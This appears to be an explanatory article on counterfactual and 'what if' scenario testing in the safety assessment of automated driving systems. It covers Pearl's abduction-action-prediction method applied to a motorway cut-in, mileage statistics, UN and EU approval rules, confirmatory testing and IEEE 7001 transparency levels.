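# "What if" scenario testing in the safety assessment of automated driving and control systems

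## What a "what if" test asks

A "what if" test examines how an automated vehicle or controller would behave in a situation it has never encountered, or has encountered only once. Safety assessors use these tests before approving a system for public use because the situations that matter most are dangerous to stage and too rare to wait for.

In an invented but ordinary example of a cut-in, an automated vehicle is travelling along a motorway at 25 metres per second (90 km/h) when a slower car, doing 15 metres per second, moves into its lane 20 metres ahead. The automated vehicle brakes, the gap shrinks to 6 metres before the speeds match, and nobody is hurt. The recording later goes to an assessor, a person or body independent of the developer who has to judge whether the system is safe enough to approve. The assessor looks at it and asks what would have happened if the slower car had moved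 in 12 metres ahead instead of 20.

### The basic terms

The assessor tests the automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task while the system is on. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles in the EU, divides that task into operational functions, which run over milliseconds (steering to keep the lane, braking for a hazard), and tactical functions, which run over seconds (choosing a lane, judging whether a gap is large enough). Handling a cut-in requires both kinds of function. The driving task does not include choosing the destination.

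An ADS works only within its operational design domain (ODD), the roads, speeds, weather and traffic its developer designed it for. If the ODD excludes heavy rain, the developer need not show that the ADS can handle a cut-in during heavy rain, but the assessor will still want to know what the vehicle does when the rain starts.

A scenario describes a sequence of events involving the tested system and its surroundings, such as "a slower car cuts in". It is a logical scenario if the speeds and the gap are given as ranges, and a concrete scenario, ready to run, if every value is fixed. The European Commission distinguishes between nominal scenarios, which are foreseeable and uneventful; critical scenarios, which involve very unlikely conditions or expose a weakness in the system; and failure scenarios, in which a component breaks. The urgency of a cut-in depends largely on the time to collision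 (TTC), which is the gap divided by the closing speed. In the recorded event, the TTC was 20 metres divided by 10 metres per second, or 2 seconds. With a 12-metre gap, it would have been 1.2 seconds.

In a closed-loop test, the system's actions change what it meets next. When the ADS brakes, the gap closes more slowly, the sensors measure this, and the next braking command changes. Playing a recorded video to the software and checking whether it commands braking is an open-loop test, because the command does not affect the video. This can show that the software missed the other car, but not whether the two vehicles would have collided.

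Engineers also distinguish verification from validation. In its systems engineering handbook, NASA summarizes verification as the question "Was the end product realized right?" and validation as "Was the right end product realized?" Suppose a specification requires the ADS to begin braking within half a second of another car crossing the lane marking. Verification tests whether the ADS brakes within that time, while validation tests whether half a second is soon enough among real drivers on real motorways. An ADS can pass every verification test and still fail validation because the specification did not account for wet roads. "What if" tests serve both purposes, but they are most useful in validation, where nobody has a complete list of what to check.

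The results go into a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A single simulated cut-in proves little by itself, but in a safety case it is offered as evidence for a specific claim, such as that the ADS avoids a collision in every cut-in where a competent human driver would. The assessor can then ask whether the test supports that claim.

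### Three kinds of question

"What if a car cuts in 12 metres ahead?" can mean three different things, and each calls for its own evidence.

A "what if" question may be a forward hypothetical that refers to no recorded event: what will the ADS do if this happens? The tester sets up a 12-metre cut-in, for example, in simulation or on a track, and a closed-loop run shows how the ADS responds under those conditions. The run doesn't show how often such cut-ins occur on real roads or why something happened on a particular day.

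Hart and Knoll (2020), in *Counterfactual Policy Evaluation for Decision-Making in Autonomous Driving*, used questions of this kind as a safety check. They trained a driving program to merge onto a motorway, but it performed poorly, reaching its goal in 32% of episodes and colliding in 48%. Before letting it act, they made several copies of the current traffic situation. In each copy, they made one neighbouring vehicle brake, hold its speed or accelerate regardless of the traffic around it, and simulated the next second. If too large a share of the copies ended in a collision, a conventional controller took over. The check significantly lowered the collision rate. Hart and Knoll call the copies "counterfactual worlds" and ask how the program would do if others "had behaved differently", but every copy starts from the present and simulates events that have not happened yet, so these are forward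 hypotheticals. They also cover only the behaviours chosen in advance, here three fixed accelerations.

A true counterfactual concerns what would have happened in a recorded event if one thing had been different. Counterfactual simulation estimates this by re-running the event with that one thing changed. In *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020) applied it at the robotaxi company Waymo to moments when a safety operator had taken the controls, to estimate whether the vehicle would have hit anything if the operator had not intervened. The advantage over an invented scenario is that everything up to the point of change really happened. Even so, Schwall and colleagues describe the results as "informative, but not definitive". Better models will not entirely remove that reservation, because the outcome that did not happen can never be observed.

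The assessor may also ask the system itself what it would do if a car cut in 12 metres ahead. The answer may be a planned manoeuvre or a sentence from a module that explains the system's decisions. Asking takes little effort and can expose a bad rule before track testing. But the answer is evidence only about the plan, and the outcome may differ because the cameras detect the other car late or the brakes slow the vehicle less than the plan assumes. An explanation module that is separate from the controller can also be wrong about what the controller would do. An assessor therefore has to check such answers against closed-loop runs. Whether the assessor can ask the system depends on how transparent it is. *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes IEEE 7001 as a standard that sets out measurable, testable levels of transparency for five groups of stakeholders.

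### Pearl's three steps

The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed the standard formal treatment of counterfactual questions. He arranged causal questions on a ladder with three rungs. The lowest rung covers predictions from passive observation (cars that brake late crash more often), the next covers the effects of an intervention (what happens if we shorten the gap), and the top covers counterfactuals about a particular event. *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (2022) points out that each rung requires data or assumptions beyond those needed for the rung below.

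Pearl's method for counterfactuals, the top rung of his ladder of causation, has three steps. Abduction infers the hidden circumstances from what actually happened, action changes the one thing in question, and prediction recomputes the outcome with the inferred circumstances held fixed. *Spatio-Temporal Graphical Counterfactuals* (2024) gives an example in which X₃ = 0.7X₁ + 0.4X₂ + U₃, where U₃ is hidden. The observed values are X₁ = 0.5, X₂ = 1 and X₃ = 1.5, and the question is what X₃ would have been had X₂ been 2. Abduction gives U₃ = 1.5 − 0.35 − 0.4 = 0.75. Action sets X₂ to 2, and prediction gives X₃ = 0.35 + 0.8 + 0.75 = 1.9. Skipping abduction and assuming U₃ = 0 would give 1.15.

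On the motorway the hidden amount might be the grip of the road. Suppose the log shows that the ADS started to brake 0.4 seconds after the other car entered the lane. The gap shrank by 4 metres in that time, so the speed difference was 10 metres per second. The gap then shrank by another 10 metres during braking, for a total of 14, from 20 to 6. Shedding a speed difference v over a distance d takes a deceleration of v²/2d, or 5 metres per second squared in this case. On dry asphalt a car can manage about 8. In the abduction step, the assessor infers that the road was wet and that 5 was the most the tyres could deliver. In the action step, the assessor moves the other car to 12 metres and leaves the speeds, the delay and the wet road unchanged. The prediction is that the vehicle, which needs 14 metres to match speeds but has only 12, strikes the other car with a speed difference of about 4.5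 metres per second.

A fresh simulation of a 12-metre cut-in would instead use the simulator's default dry road. The ADS again loses 4 metres to the delay, but it then brakes at 8 metres per second squared, needs only 6.25 metres more, and stays clear by 1.75 metres. Neither calculation contains an error, but the fresh run answers a forward hypothetical about dry roads, whereas the assessor had asked about that road on that day. *A Causal Framework for Decomposing Spurious Variations* (2023) states the general rule that when the abduction step is empty, the procedure answers only questions on the middle rung, those about interventions.

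The first step makes a counterfactual harder than a fresh simulation because the record may not show what the hidden circumstances were. Perhaps the road was dry, and the ADS braked at 5 because that was enough with 20 metres available. In that case, it would have braked harder at 12 metres and avoided the collision. The recorded positions fit both explanations, but only one leads to a collision. The assessor could tell them apart with access to a log of brake pressure or wheel slip. Without one, the assessor can only assign a probability to each explanation and report a probability of collision. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) warns that counterfactual answers depend strongly on the details of the causal model, including how it represents the hidden variables.

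Asking what would have happened if the gap had been 12 metres instead of 20 leaves open why the gap was shorter. Pearl's method keeps the background conditions of the real event and sets the gap directly, so the same driver with the same habits cuts in at 12 metres. In real traffic, drivers who leave 12 metres may differ from those who leave 20, perhaps because they are more hurried or more likely to brake straight afterwards. *Backtracking Counterfactuals* develops the alternative reading, which keeps the causal laws intact and traces the shorter gap to different background conditions. Pearl's reading is usually better for the assessor because it isolates the effect of the gap, but it does not show how the ADS performs around aggressive drivers.

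Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?*, measured what a prediction loses when it leaves abduction out. They studied driving world models, neural networks that take a stretch of camera video and a chosen path for the vehicle and generate the video that would follow. Developers have presented such output as counterfactual. Write H for the history up to the point of change, a′ for the alternative action, F⁺ for the footage of what then really happened, w for the hidden state of the world and Y for the resulting video. The usual procedure computes

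p(Y | H, a′) = ∫ p(Y | w, a′) p(w | H) dw,

while the counterfactual is

p(Yₐ′ | H, F⁺) = ∫ p(Y | w, a′) p(w | H, F⁺) dw.

The two differ only in the last factor, where the usual procedure weights possible worlds without using F⁺. If the other car cut in just after the history ends, the model receives no evidence of it and may generate a plausible video of an empty lane.

To test this, Zhang and colleagues needed to know what would have happened if the vehicle had acted differently. Real driving never shows this, so they used CARLA, a driving simulator that can run the same situation more than once. For each of 186 cases, they recorded three runs: the original event, the same event with the automated vehicle accelerating, slowing or stopping instead, and the changed action without the event. They then scored each video generated by a world model on a scale from 0, if it matched the run without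 the event, to 1, if it matched the true counterfactual. The two models' average scores were between 0.24 and 0.38, depending on the model and the image-comparison method. In one illustrated example, where another car cuts in, one model deleted that car and the other left it in its original lane. When Zhang and colleagues projected the recorded footage into the new camera position and let the models fill in only what was missing, the averages rose to between 0.64 and 0.70.

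This is good evidence that the missing step matters, though the test conditions were easy. The other vehicles followed fixed scripts, the predictions covered only one second, and the score measures whether the images look right, not whether the vehicles collide. Over a longer period, the other driver would react, and the assessor would have to infer something about that driver too.

### Why road mileage is too slow

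One might hope to avoid all this by driving the vehicle on public roads until its record speaks for itself. The difficulty is that serious crashes are rare per mile, even with people at the wheel. In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the RAND Corporation, worked out how many miles such a demonstration would take. American drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. If a vehicle has a probability R of getting through any one mile without a fatal crash, then the number of miles n that it must drive without one, to support the claim with confidence C, is

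n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R).

Showing with 95% confidence that automated vehicles have a fatality rate no higher than that of human drivers would take about 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 vehicles driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. A single death along the way would raise the requirement to roughly 435 million miles at the same confidence level.

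Even a perfect record of that length would show only that the vehicles are probably no worse than people. To show that they are better takes far more driving, as Kalra and Paddock calculated for three kinds of event:

| What the miles must show, with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human one, with no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
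| Rate known to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% lower than the human one (80% chance of detecting it) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The same fleet would need about 500 years to drive the 11 billion miles. The American death rate used as the target also changes over time (it was 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994), and the software under test changes much faster.

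Later writers have disputed the statistics. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) notes that models from RAND, Mobileye and Volvo all arrived at billions of miles, and objects that they all used the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. The objection does not apply to the figure of 275 million miles, which rests on the binomial distribution, and it has little force against the 11 billion, because one would expect about 99 deaths over that distance. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 post on a system-safety mailing list, raises a deeper objection. It argues that Kalra and Paddock treat the vehicle as if nobody knew anything about it except its mileage, whereas no one would build such a vehicle without abundant precautions. On this view, the miles add to confidence that the developer already has. But the author concedes that strong claims remain hard to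 prove, and that confidence after safe driving depends heavily on prior confidence. Scenario tests are one of the main sources of that prior confidence.

Mileage has become much more informative since 2016, when Google's test fleet had 55 vehicles. In its 2026 comparison with average human drivers over the same distance, Waymo reports 92% fewer crashes involving serious injury or worse, a difference of 35 crashes. That implies about 38 expected crashes and 3 observed, enough to show a real difference in crashes of that severity if the human benchmark is fair, though the figure doesn't isolate deaths. Waymo could collect these miles only because its vehicles were already in service. An assessor deciding on a new system, or on an existing one in a new city, has no such record.

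Ordinary driving also produces few of the situations an assessor wants to see. Most miles pass without another vehicle cutting in 12 metres ahead, but a simulator can produce this on demand and vary the gap, the speeds and the road surface. Regulators therefore ask for several kinds of evidence. In June 2026, UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported the adoption of the first global rules for automated driving, which include a shared method of validation. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises the proposal for the global technical regulation as requiring virtual, track and real-world testing, as well as a safety case.

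## What approval rules require of scenario tests

The global rules of June 2026 take two legal forms with the same technical content. The UN Global Technical Regulation (GTR) on automated driving systems falls under a 1998 treaty, whose members each write the rules into national law in their own way. UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 treaty, in which one country's authority approves a vehicle type and the other members recognise the approval.

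According to the session report on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations, twelve members of the 1998 treaty, including China, the EU, Japan, the UK and the US, established the GTR by consensus on 24 June 2026, while Albania, Azerbaijan and Tunisia abstained. The vote did not change national law. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a notice from the US vehicle safety regulator, explains that each member is expected to start its own process for adopting all or part of the GTR, and gives written reasons if it finds that it cannot.

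The Regulation will legally remain a draft until at least the end of January 2027. On 30 July, the United Nations (2026) notified the members of the 1958 treaty that the text would count as adopted unless more than a fifth of them objected within six months. UN News was therefore premature in June when it expected the rules to enter into force in about a month.

### What the assessor must establish

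Both texts require the assessor to decide whether the ADS is free from unreasonable safety risk and drives at least as well as a competent and careful human. The wording is broad. In its comments to NHTSA, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), the US car industry's trade association, quoted the January 2026 draft. The draft required performance "at least to the level of a competent and careful human driver", and stated that "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause collisions" and that the ADS "shall comply with traffic rules". The safety case had to address "reasonably foreseeable" situations, but the Alliance found no guidance on how many scenarios would be enough.

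The Alliance seems to overstate its objection that the collision rule is absolute and ignores stopping distances and the unpredictability of other drivers. If a car cuts in only 5 metres ahead, at the speeds of the recorded cut-in, the ADS will hit it even with instant braking on a dry road, because it needs 6.25 metres to match speeds. On an ordinary reading, the other driver caused that collision, so the ADS has not broken the rule. The word "cause" still complicates testing, because although a simulator can show that two vehicles touched, the assessor must decide which was responsible.

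The rules cover nominal, critical and failure situations, the same three classes that the EU uses for scenarios. For failures, late amendments summarised by GlobalAutoRegs require the manufacturer to describe how the ADS responds, for instance by falling back on a redundant system or withdrawing some functions. According to Consumer Reports (2026), a US consumer organisation, the draft would also require an assessor to examine whether the ADS reacts to priority vehicles, avoids unreasonable disruption to traffic and, where necessary, stops safely at the edge of the ODD.

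Definitions affect which scenarios a manufacturer must consider. An annex describes the behaviour of animals in as much detail as that of pedestrians and cyclists, yet animals do not count as "other road users". In May 2026 an expert from the organisation Sentient Futures proposed including them. Some other experts asked whether an ADS would then have to respond to insects, and the group postponed the question to a later session.

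Scenario tests are only part of the evidence. The rules combine them with an audit of the manufacturer and with reports from vehicles already in service:

| Part of the assessment | What the manufacturer supplies | What the assessor does | How it bears on scenario tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety management system | Processes for controlling risk, from development through use on the road | Audits the processes | Shows whether the manufacturer has a sound way of finding scenarios and retesting after updates |
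| Test environments | Evidence that its simulations, track tests and road tests are credible | Assesses that evidence | Determines how much weight a test result can bear |
| Safety case | Claims about the ADS within its ODD, with arguments and evidence | Reviews the case and may run confirmatory tests | Test results support particular claims |
| In-service monitoring | Reports of serious events and of wider trends | Follows performance after approval | Real events reveal scenarios that nobody had listed |

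Regulators call the combination of virtual, track and real-world testing "multi-pillar" validation. Each kind of test makes up for a weakness in the others. Simulated runs are easy to vary, but they use models of the tyres and sensors. Track tests use real brakes, but each run takes time to stage and the other car follows a script. Only tests on public roads include drivers who aren't following a script. The June amendments also require the manufacturer to document the scope and limitations of every simulation toolchain, the linked set of programs that produces a virtual test. The section "Checking that the simulation can be believed" covers how a manufacturer shows that a simulation is credible.

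The monitoring rules that apply after approval distinguish "critical" occurrences from less serious "significant" ones and require periodic reports of trends. Vehicles must also carry a data recorder, and the June amendments require images from seven seconds before an event to seven seconds after it. Investigators can later use this record to replay a real event with one thing changed.

### How confirmatory testing works

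The manufacturer makes the argument in the safety case and has run most of the tests in it. Confirmatory testing lets the assessor check a claim with a test the assessor chooses. The January draft left this testing "at the option of the Contracting Party", so one country might test every ADS while another tests none.

Negotiators have been settling the practical details in a separate guidance document. According to GlobalAutoRegs, it explains the rules and gives examples without adding obligations. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026) states that the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations may adopt it in March 2027. Until then, the proposals for the document are the best indication of how a confirmatory test would run.

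Before running any tests, the assessor reads the manufacturer's test evidence and looks for omissions. Suppose a manufacturer has simulated cut-ins at gaps from 15 to 40 metres, all on dry roads. A proposal from the engineering standards body SAE International, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, would let the assessor ask for evidence on 12-metre gaps and wet roads. The assessor could also vary the starting conditions or parameter ranges, if the variations are reasonable and the toolchain can handle them. At this stage the manufacturer still supplies the additional evidence, under protocols agreed with the assessor.

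The assessor then picks the scenarios for the confirmatory test. A European Commission proposal, also on GlobalAutoRegs, bases the choice on the ADS feature under test, its ODD and the scenarios in the safety case. The assessor may draw on the manufacturer's description of the system, its safety concept (how the design keeps risk down) and the claims in its safety case. If the manufacturer claims that the ADS avoids every cut-in collision that a competent driver would avoid, the assessor might choose a gap near the limit of what that driver could handle. The scenario may lie inside the ODD, at its boundary or outside it, so the assessor can include heavy rain even if the ODD excludes it.

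The test may be virtual, as long as it stays within the scope and capability of the toolchain. Virtual testing makes it practical to run many variations, but the check is weaker if the assessor uses the manufacturer's simulator. If that simulator overstates tyre grip, the assessor's 12-metre cut-in will turn out as well as the manufacturer's 15-metre one because of the same error. A single run on a wet track could expose the error. The GTR also provides for track and road tests, although the Alliance warns that confirmatory tests on public roads raise safety and liability concerns.

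The assessor compares its test results with the manufacturer's. SAE has proposed narrowing the stated purpose of this comparison. GlobalAutoRegs reports that SAE's revision changes "trustworthy" to "accurate" and makes the aim to verify the accuracy of the manufacturer's testing, except for road tests that cannot be repeated exactly. An assessor checking accuracy will mostly repeat the manufacturer's runs, and has less reason to try something new than one deciding whether to trust the safety case. In SAE's scheme, the assessor looks for missing scenarios at the earlier stage, by asking the manufacturer to run tests. The Commission's proposal leaves more room for the assessor to run unexpected scenarios directly, which is the better way to find out whether the manufacturer has overlooked something.

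GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) describes, in an August proposal, what happens after an apparent failure. The assessor sends the results to the manufacturer, which runs the same tests. If the manufacturer gets consistent results, it develops a remedy and sends evidence that the remedy works. If its results differ, the two sides discuss the discrepancy and agree on what to do next. Repeating the test is sensible because a fault in the assessor's set-up can look like a fault in the ADS. But the two sides may not agree, and the Alliance noted that the January draft contained neither a process for resolving disagreements nor an appeal.

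### Audit in place of fixed tests

A conventional vehicle standard specifies a test and a numerical limit, such as the distance within which a car must stop from a given speed. The ADS rules mostly omit such limits. In March 2026, Japan's representative, a co-chair of the drafting group, told the UN vehicle forum that the rules rely more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring "than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria" (GlobalAutoRegs, *Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). The law firm Sidley interprets the rules the same way in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) and calls this a "safety assurance" approach.

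One reason for the choice is that nobody yet knows what the numbers should be. The Alliance quotes NHTSA's acknowledgement in January 2025 that the data, methods and metrics for ADS performance standards "do not yet exist". Developers can also prepare for a published test. If every ADS had to handle a cut-in at 20 metres on a dry road, developers would make sure theirs did, but passing would be little evidence that the system could handle one at 12 metres in the rain. One set of tests also would not suit both a parking system and a motorway lorry.

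AAMVA (2026), the association of American motor vehicle administrators, also supports the approach because it makes manufacturers responsible for identifying hazards and showing, with evidence, how they have dealt with them. Consumer Reports likewise values the requirement for both a management system and a safety case, since an assessor can learn little from a test passed once about software that changes afterwards. Both organisations, however, make independent review a condition of their support. AAMVA wants third parties to review safety cases and the public to see summaries. Consumer Reports warns that without independent evaluation, safety cases could become "unreviewed self-attestations".

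The most serious objection is that the rules set a standard without defining how to measure it. Consumer Reports and the Alliance, which seldom want the same thing from a regulator, both complain that nobody can show equivalence to a "competent and careful human driver" until someone defines that driver. The Alliance adds that a duty to cover foreseeable situations, without defining how much coverage is enough, creates "an infinite test space". Two competent assessors could read the same safety case, including its simulated cut-ins, and reach opposite decisions. "Deciding what counts as a pass" covers attempts to quantify the human benchmark.

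The 1958 treaty provides for mutual recognition, so an approval from one authority carries over to the other members that apply the Regulation. In January 2026 Switzerland asked whether the draft's provisions on the competence of approval authorities would also apply to authorities that only receive an approval. The UK's representative replied that they applied only to authorities granting one. A country that accepts an imported vehicle therefore depends on the skill of the authority that assessed it. The Alliance maintains that no jurisdiction can yet assess safety cases in the depth envisaged in the GTR. It is a trade body that opposes review before deployment, so it has an interest in saying this, but the same concern applies to any system that replaces fixed tests with expert judgment.

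The two critics disagree about the remedy. Consumer Reports asks for more independent checking. The Alliance prefers audits of a manufacturer's testing to confirmatory tests, would allow internal reviewers if they are organisationally separate, and objects to rules on the qualifications of simulation staff. Its case for clearer criteria is strong, but its proposal on confirmatory testing would make the central problem worse. If the rules set few fixed tests, an assessor's own test is one of the few ways to find out whether the ADS behaves as documented. An audit can confirm that a manufacturer followed its procedure for simulating cut-ins but still miss an error in the procedure.

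### The EU's listed scenarios

The EU's own approval rules, introduced in 2022, give scenarios a more prominent place. The European Commission wrote in the preamble to Regulation 2022/1426 that the assessment "relies heavily on the traffic scenarios" relevant to each use of the vehicle. The regulation covers vehicles that carry people or goods within a predefined area, vehicles that run between fixed points, and automated valet parking. A manufacturer applying for approval must describe how it selected nominal, critical and failure scenarios, which methods and tools it used, and what acceptance criteria it applied. An annex lists traffic scenarios to consider and gives principles for deriving others from the operational design domain.

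According to the French transport ministry's directorate for infrastructure and mobility, DGITM (2025), the manufacturer tries to cover as many foreseeable situations as possible, and about ten "essential" scenarios, common to all uses, must be tested. Most of the ten have fixed parameters. Authorities can use the essential scenarios to compare vehicles, and the wider coverage makes it harder to pass by preparing for those scenarios alone.

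The EU rules define unreasonable risk as an overall level of risk higher than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. The UN wording instead uses the performance of a competent and careful driver as the standard. Because the EU definition compares overall risk across an operation, an ADS that handled ordinary traffic very well and sudden cut-ins badly might satisfy that definition, taken alone, and still fall short of a careful driver in cut-ins.

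The European Commission amended the regulation in March 2026. Vehicle types approved under the original scheme were limited to 1,500 registrations a year across the EU. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) prepares for lifting that limit, beginning with valet parking, and adds technical requirements for parking systems. These systems may drive no faster than 30 km/h and must avoid every collision with a road user or obstacle that cuts in, crosses or stands in the vehicle's path in the direction of driving.

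The approval rules for these systems list test scenarios but leave the authority some discretion. In one scenario, the tester puts an object in the vehicle's path in each applicable position from a list of eight, including behind a curve, near the top of a downward ramp and in the middle of a parking space. The vehicle must stop, then continue once the tester removes the object. The manufacturer selects the listed scenarios that fit the system's ODD. The approval authority sets the pass and fail criteria and can order additional scenarios.

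The manufacturer specifies the test object, which represents the smallest vulnerable road user that the system "is able to detect and react to". Read literally, this rule could allow a system with poor sensors to be tested with a larger and easier object than a system with good ones. An authority that notices this problem can guard against it through its pass criteria or by adding test conditions.

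### The United States, the United Kingdom and China

The US federal government does not approve vehicles before sale. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles to the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, and NHTSA investigates defects and orders recalls later. Ahsan, Al Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *National and State-Level Approaches to Automated Vehicle Certification*, point out that these standards do not explicitly address driverless systems. The vote for the GTR did not change this. The Alliance, which favoured the vote, argues that NHTSA has no legal authority to conduct the pre-deployment review that the GTR describes.

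NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (July 2026) reported that the agency had begun work on ADS performance requirements and on modernising the existing standards. Meanwhile, a manufacturer whose vehicle does not meet every standard can apply for an exemption to deploy it commercially, for example on the ground that the vehicle is at least as safe overall as one that complies. NHTSA now attaches an operational authorisation suited to what the ADS can currently do, and can widen it as the system develops. Scenario tests could help support an application, but a driverless vehicle that already meets the standards does not need an exemption.

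The states decide who may operate on their roads. Ahsan and colleagues reviewed ten jurisdictions and sorted most of them into three groups, as of January 2026. Georgia and North Carolina require little beyond registration, insurance and compliance with existing law. Arizona and Washington also require self-certification through an official channel, a plan for dealing with the police, and crash reports. California, Pennsylvania, Texas and the District of Columbia require a permit or authorisation, which Texas introduced only in September 2025. California ties its authorisation to a certified ODD and issues separate permits for testing with a driver, testing without one, and deployment. The requirements that separate the groups do not include a scenario test, so even a permit does not necessarily mean that an assessor has examined how the vehicle handles a 12-metre cut-in.

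The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 creates an authorisation scheme with a safety benchmark close to the UN's. The government must write its safety principles so that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The Act leaves the detailed tests to later regulations. The UK and the European Commission have also proposed allowing virtual tests to replace physical ones in other UN vehicle rules, with the ADS Regulation as the model. GlobalAutoRegs reports that a workshop on that proposal left several issues open, including how qualified the authorities must be and how large a safety margin a simulated result needs.

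China may end up with the most specific requirements of the three. According to GlobalAutoRegs, its representative told the UN working group in January 2026 that the national regulation builds on the draft GTR but contains additional and more detailed provisions. In June, China said it was willing to implement the global rules. More detail would partly answer the complaint about missing criteria, but a safety case written for the UN rules might then need further tests to satisfy a Chinese assessor.

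### What the voluntary standards add

Regulations specify what a manufacturer has to demonstrate, and much of the method comes from industry standards. ISO 26262, the established standard for functional safety, covers hazards from malfunctions, such as a radar that stops working. ISO 21448 covers hazards from a system that works as built but does not perform well enough. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) describes the subject of ISO 21448 as performance limitations and foreseeable misuse. The standard would apply, for example, to a working radar that fails to detect a car cutting in through spray, and many "what if" tests look for this kind of weakness.

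ISO 34502 provides a framework for evaluating safety through scenarios (see "Choosing and describing the scenarios"). UL 4600, an American standard, sets out the topics and hazards that a safety case should address. This helps a reviewer notice what a manufacturer has left out, but the standard does not prescribe particular road tests or a passing score. The newer ISO/TS 5083:2025 offers a broader framework for ADS safety, which *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) applies to both testing and monitoring after deployment.

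All of these standards are voluntary, though laws can adopt their ideas. The EU regulation defines "functional safety" as the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctions, and "operational safety" as the absence of unreasonable risk when the system falls short without a fault. This closely matches the split between ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. In the US, a duty to submit safety cases aligned with UL 4600 and ISO 21448 is only one of the options under discussion, according to Ahsan and colleagues. The Alliance wants regulators to accept compliance with international standards as proof that a manufacturer meets the matching parts of the GTR. That would avoid duplicate paperwork on management processes, but it could not replace the test results, because a manufacturer can follow ISO 21448 carefully and still build an ADS that brakes too late.

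## How transparency levels decide which tests an assessor can run

The tests an assessor can run depend on what the developer hands over. An assessor with only the vehicle can stage the 12-metre cut-in on a track and measure what happens. With the developer's simulator, the assessor can run thousands of cut-ins on wet and dry roads. The law determines how much a developer must disclose (see "What approval rules require of scenario tests"), and IEEE 7001-2021, a voluntary standard from the engineering association IEEE, provides a scale for describing actual disclosure.

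### The scale

IEEE (2022) approved the standard in December 2021 and published it in March 2022. According to AI Standards Hub's *IEEE Standard for Transparency of Autonomous Systems* (2022), the standard covers all autonomous systems, from medical diagnosis software to vehicles with an ADS. One reason it gives for transparency, in the statement of purpose reproduced by GlobalSpec (2021), is that verification and validation require finding out how and why a system made correct decisions as well as wrong ones. For example, an ADS that brakes for a cut-in only because it detects the other car's brake lights will pass many tests but fail if those lights are broken.

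The individual levels are best documented in the draft standard, then called P7001. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) sets out the draft, and Winfield chaired the working group that wrote it. The level definitions below come from that paper, which abbreviates the wording and limits some of it to robots. A contract that specifies a level should use the wording of the published standard, which IEEE distributes free.

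The draft grades transparency separately for five groups: users, the general public and bystanders, safety certification agencies, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. IEEE's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* lists the same five for the published standard, under slightly different names. Each group has its own scale from 0 (no transparency) to 5, and a system can score high for one group and low for another. Every level from 1 up describes a property that the system, its documents or its developer's processes either demonstrably have or lack, so there are no half levels.

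| Level | Users (draft) | Accident investigators (draft) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | A manual that explains how the robot will behave in different circumstances | A device that records and plays back the situation around the robot before and during an accident |
| 2 | The manual as an interactive visualisation or simulation | A time-stamped log of sensor inputs, user commands and actuator outputs |
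| 3 | A "why did you just do that?" function | The same log in an open or industry format, with high-level decisions added |
| 4 | A "what would you do if … ?" function | The reasons for those decisions as well |
| 5 | Not defined | Tools for visualising the log as well |

Unlike the investigators' levels, the users' levels are not cumulative, so a vehicle can have a "what would you do if" function and no manual. The draft also counts a system as compliant if it reaches level 1 for a single group, which a user manual alone would achieve. Winfield and colleagues therefore call a bare statement of compliance misleading and want the level for each group reported.

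An assessor falls into the group of certification agencies. At the lowest level, this group receives documents showing how the developer verified and validated the system, including at least a technical specification. The paper's worked examples place descriptions of the system and its validation at level 2, and a high-level simulation model at level 3. Higher levels may add the source code, everything needed to repeat the verification and validation, and, for systems that learn, details of the training data's contents and origin. The paper does not divide these items between levels 4 and 5, so a specification should list them by name.

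### What each kind of access makes possible

A black-box test treats the system as sealed. The tester controls what happens around the vehicle and records what the vehicle does. The Michigan tests in "Searching for failures and estimating how often they occur" are of this kind. In a white-box test the tester can also inspect or alter what is inside. IEEE 7001 doesn't prescribe tests for its levels, but one can work out what each kind of access allows:

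| What the assessor has | Level in the draft | Tests it permits | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vehicle alone | 0 for certifiers | Black-box runs on a track or road | Events too dangerous or too numerous to stage |
| Documents on the system and its validation | Lowest level and level 2 for certifiers | The same runs, aimed at omissions in the developer's testing | Errors in simulated results that no physical run repeats |
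| A high-level simulation model | 3 for certifiers | Many virtual variations of gap, speed and road surface | Faults in parts that the model simplifies |
| Time-stamped logs | 2 and above for investigators | With a simulator, replays of a real event with one thing changed | At level 2, the decisions behind the commands |
| Source code, training-data details and the materials to repeat tests | Higher levels for certifiers | Re-running the developer's own simulations; altering one input or component inside the software | Often, why a large neural network produced a particular output |

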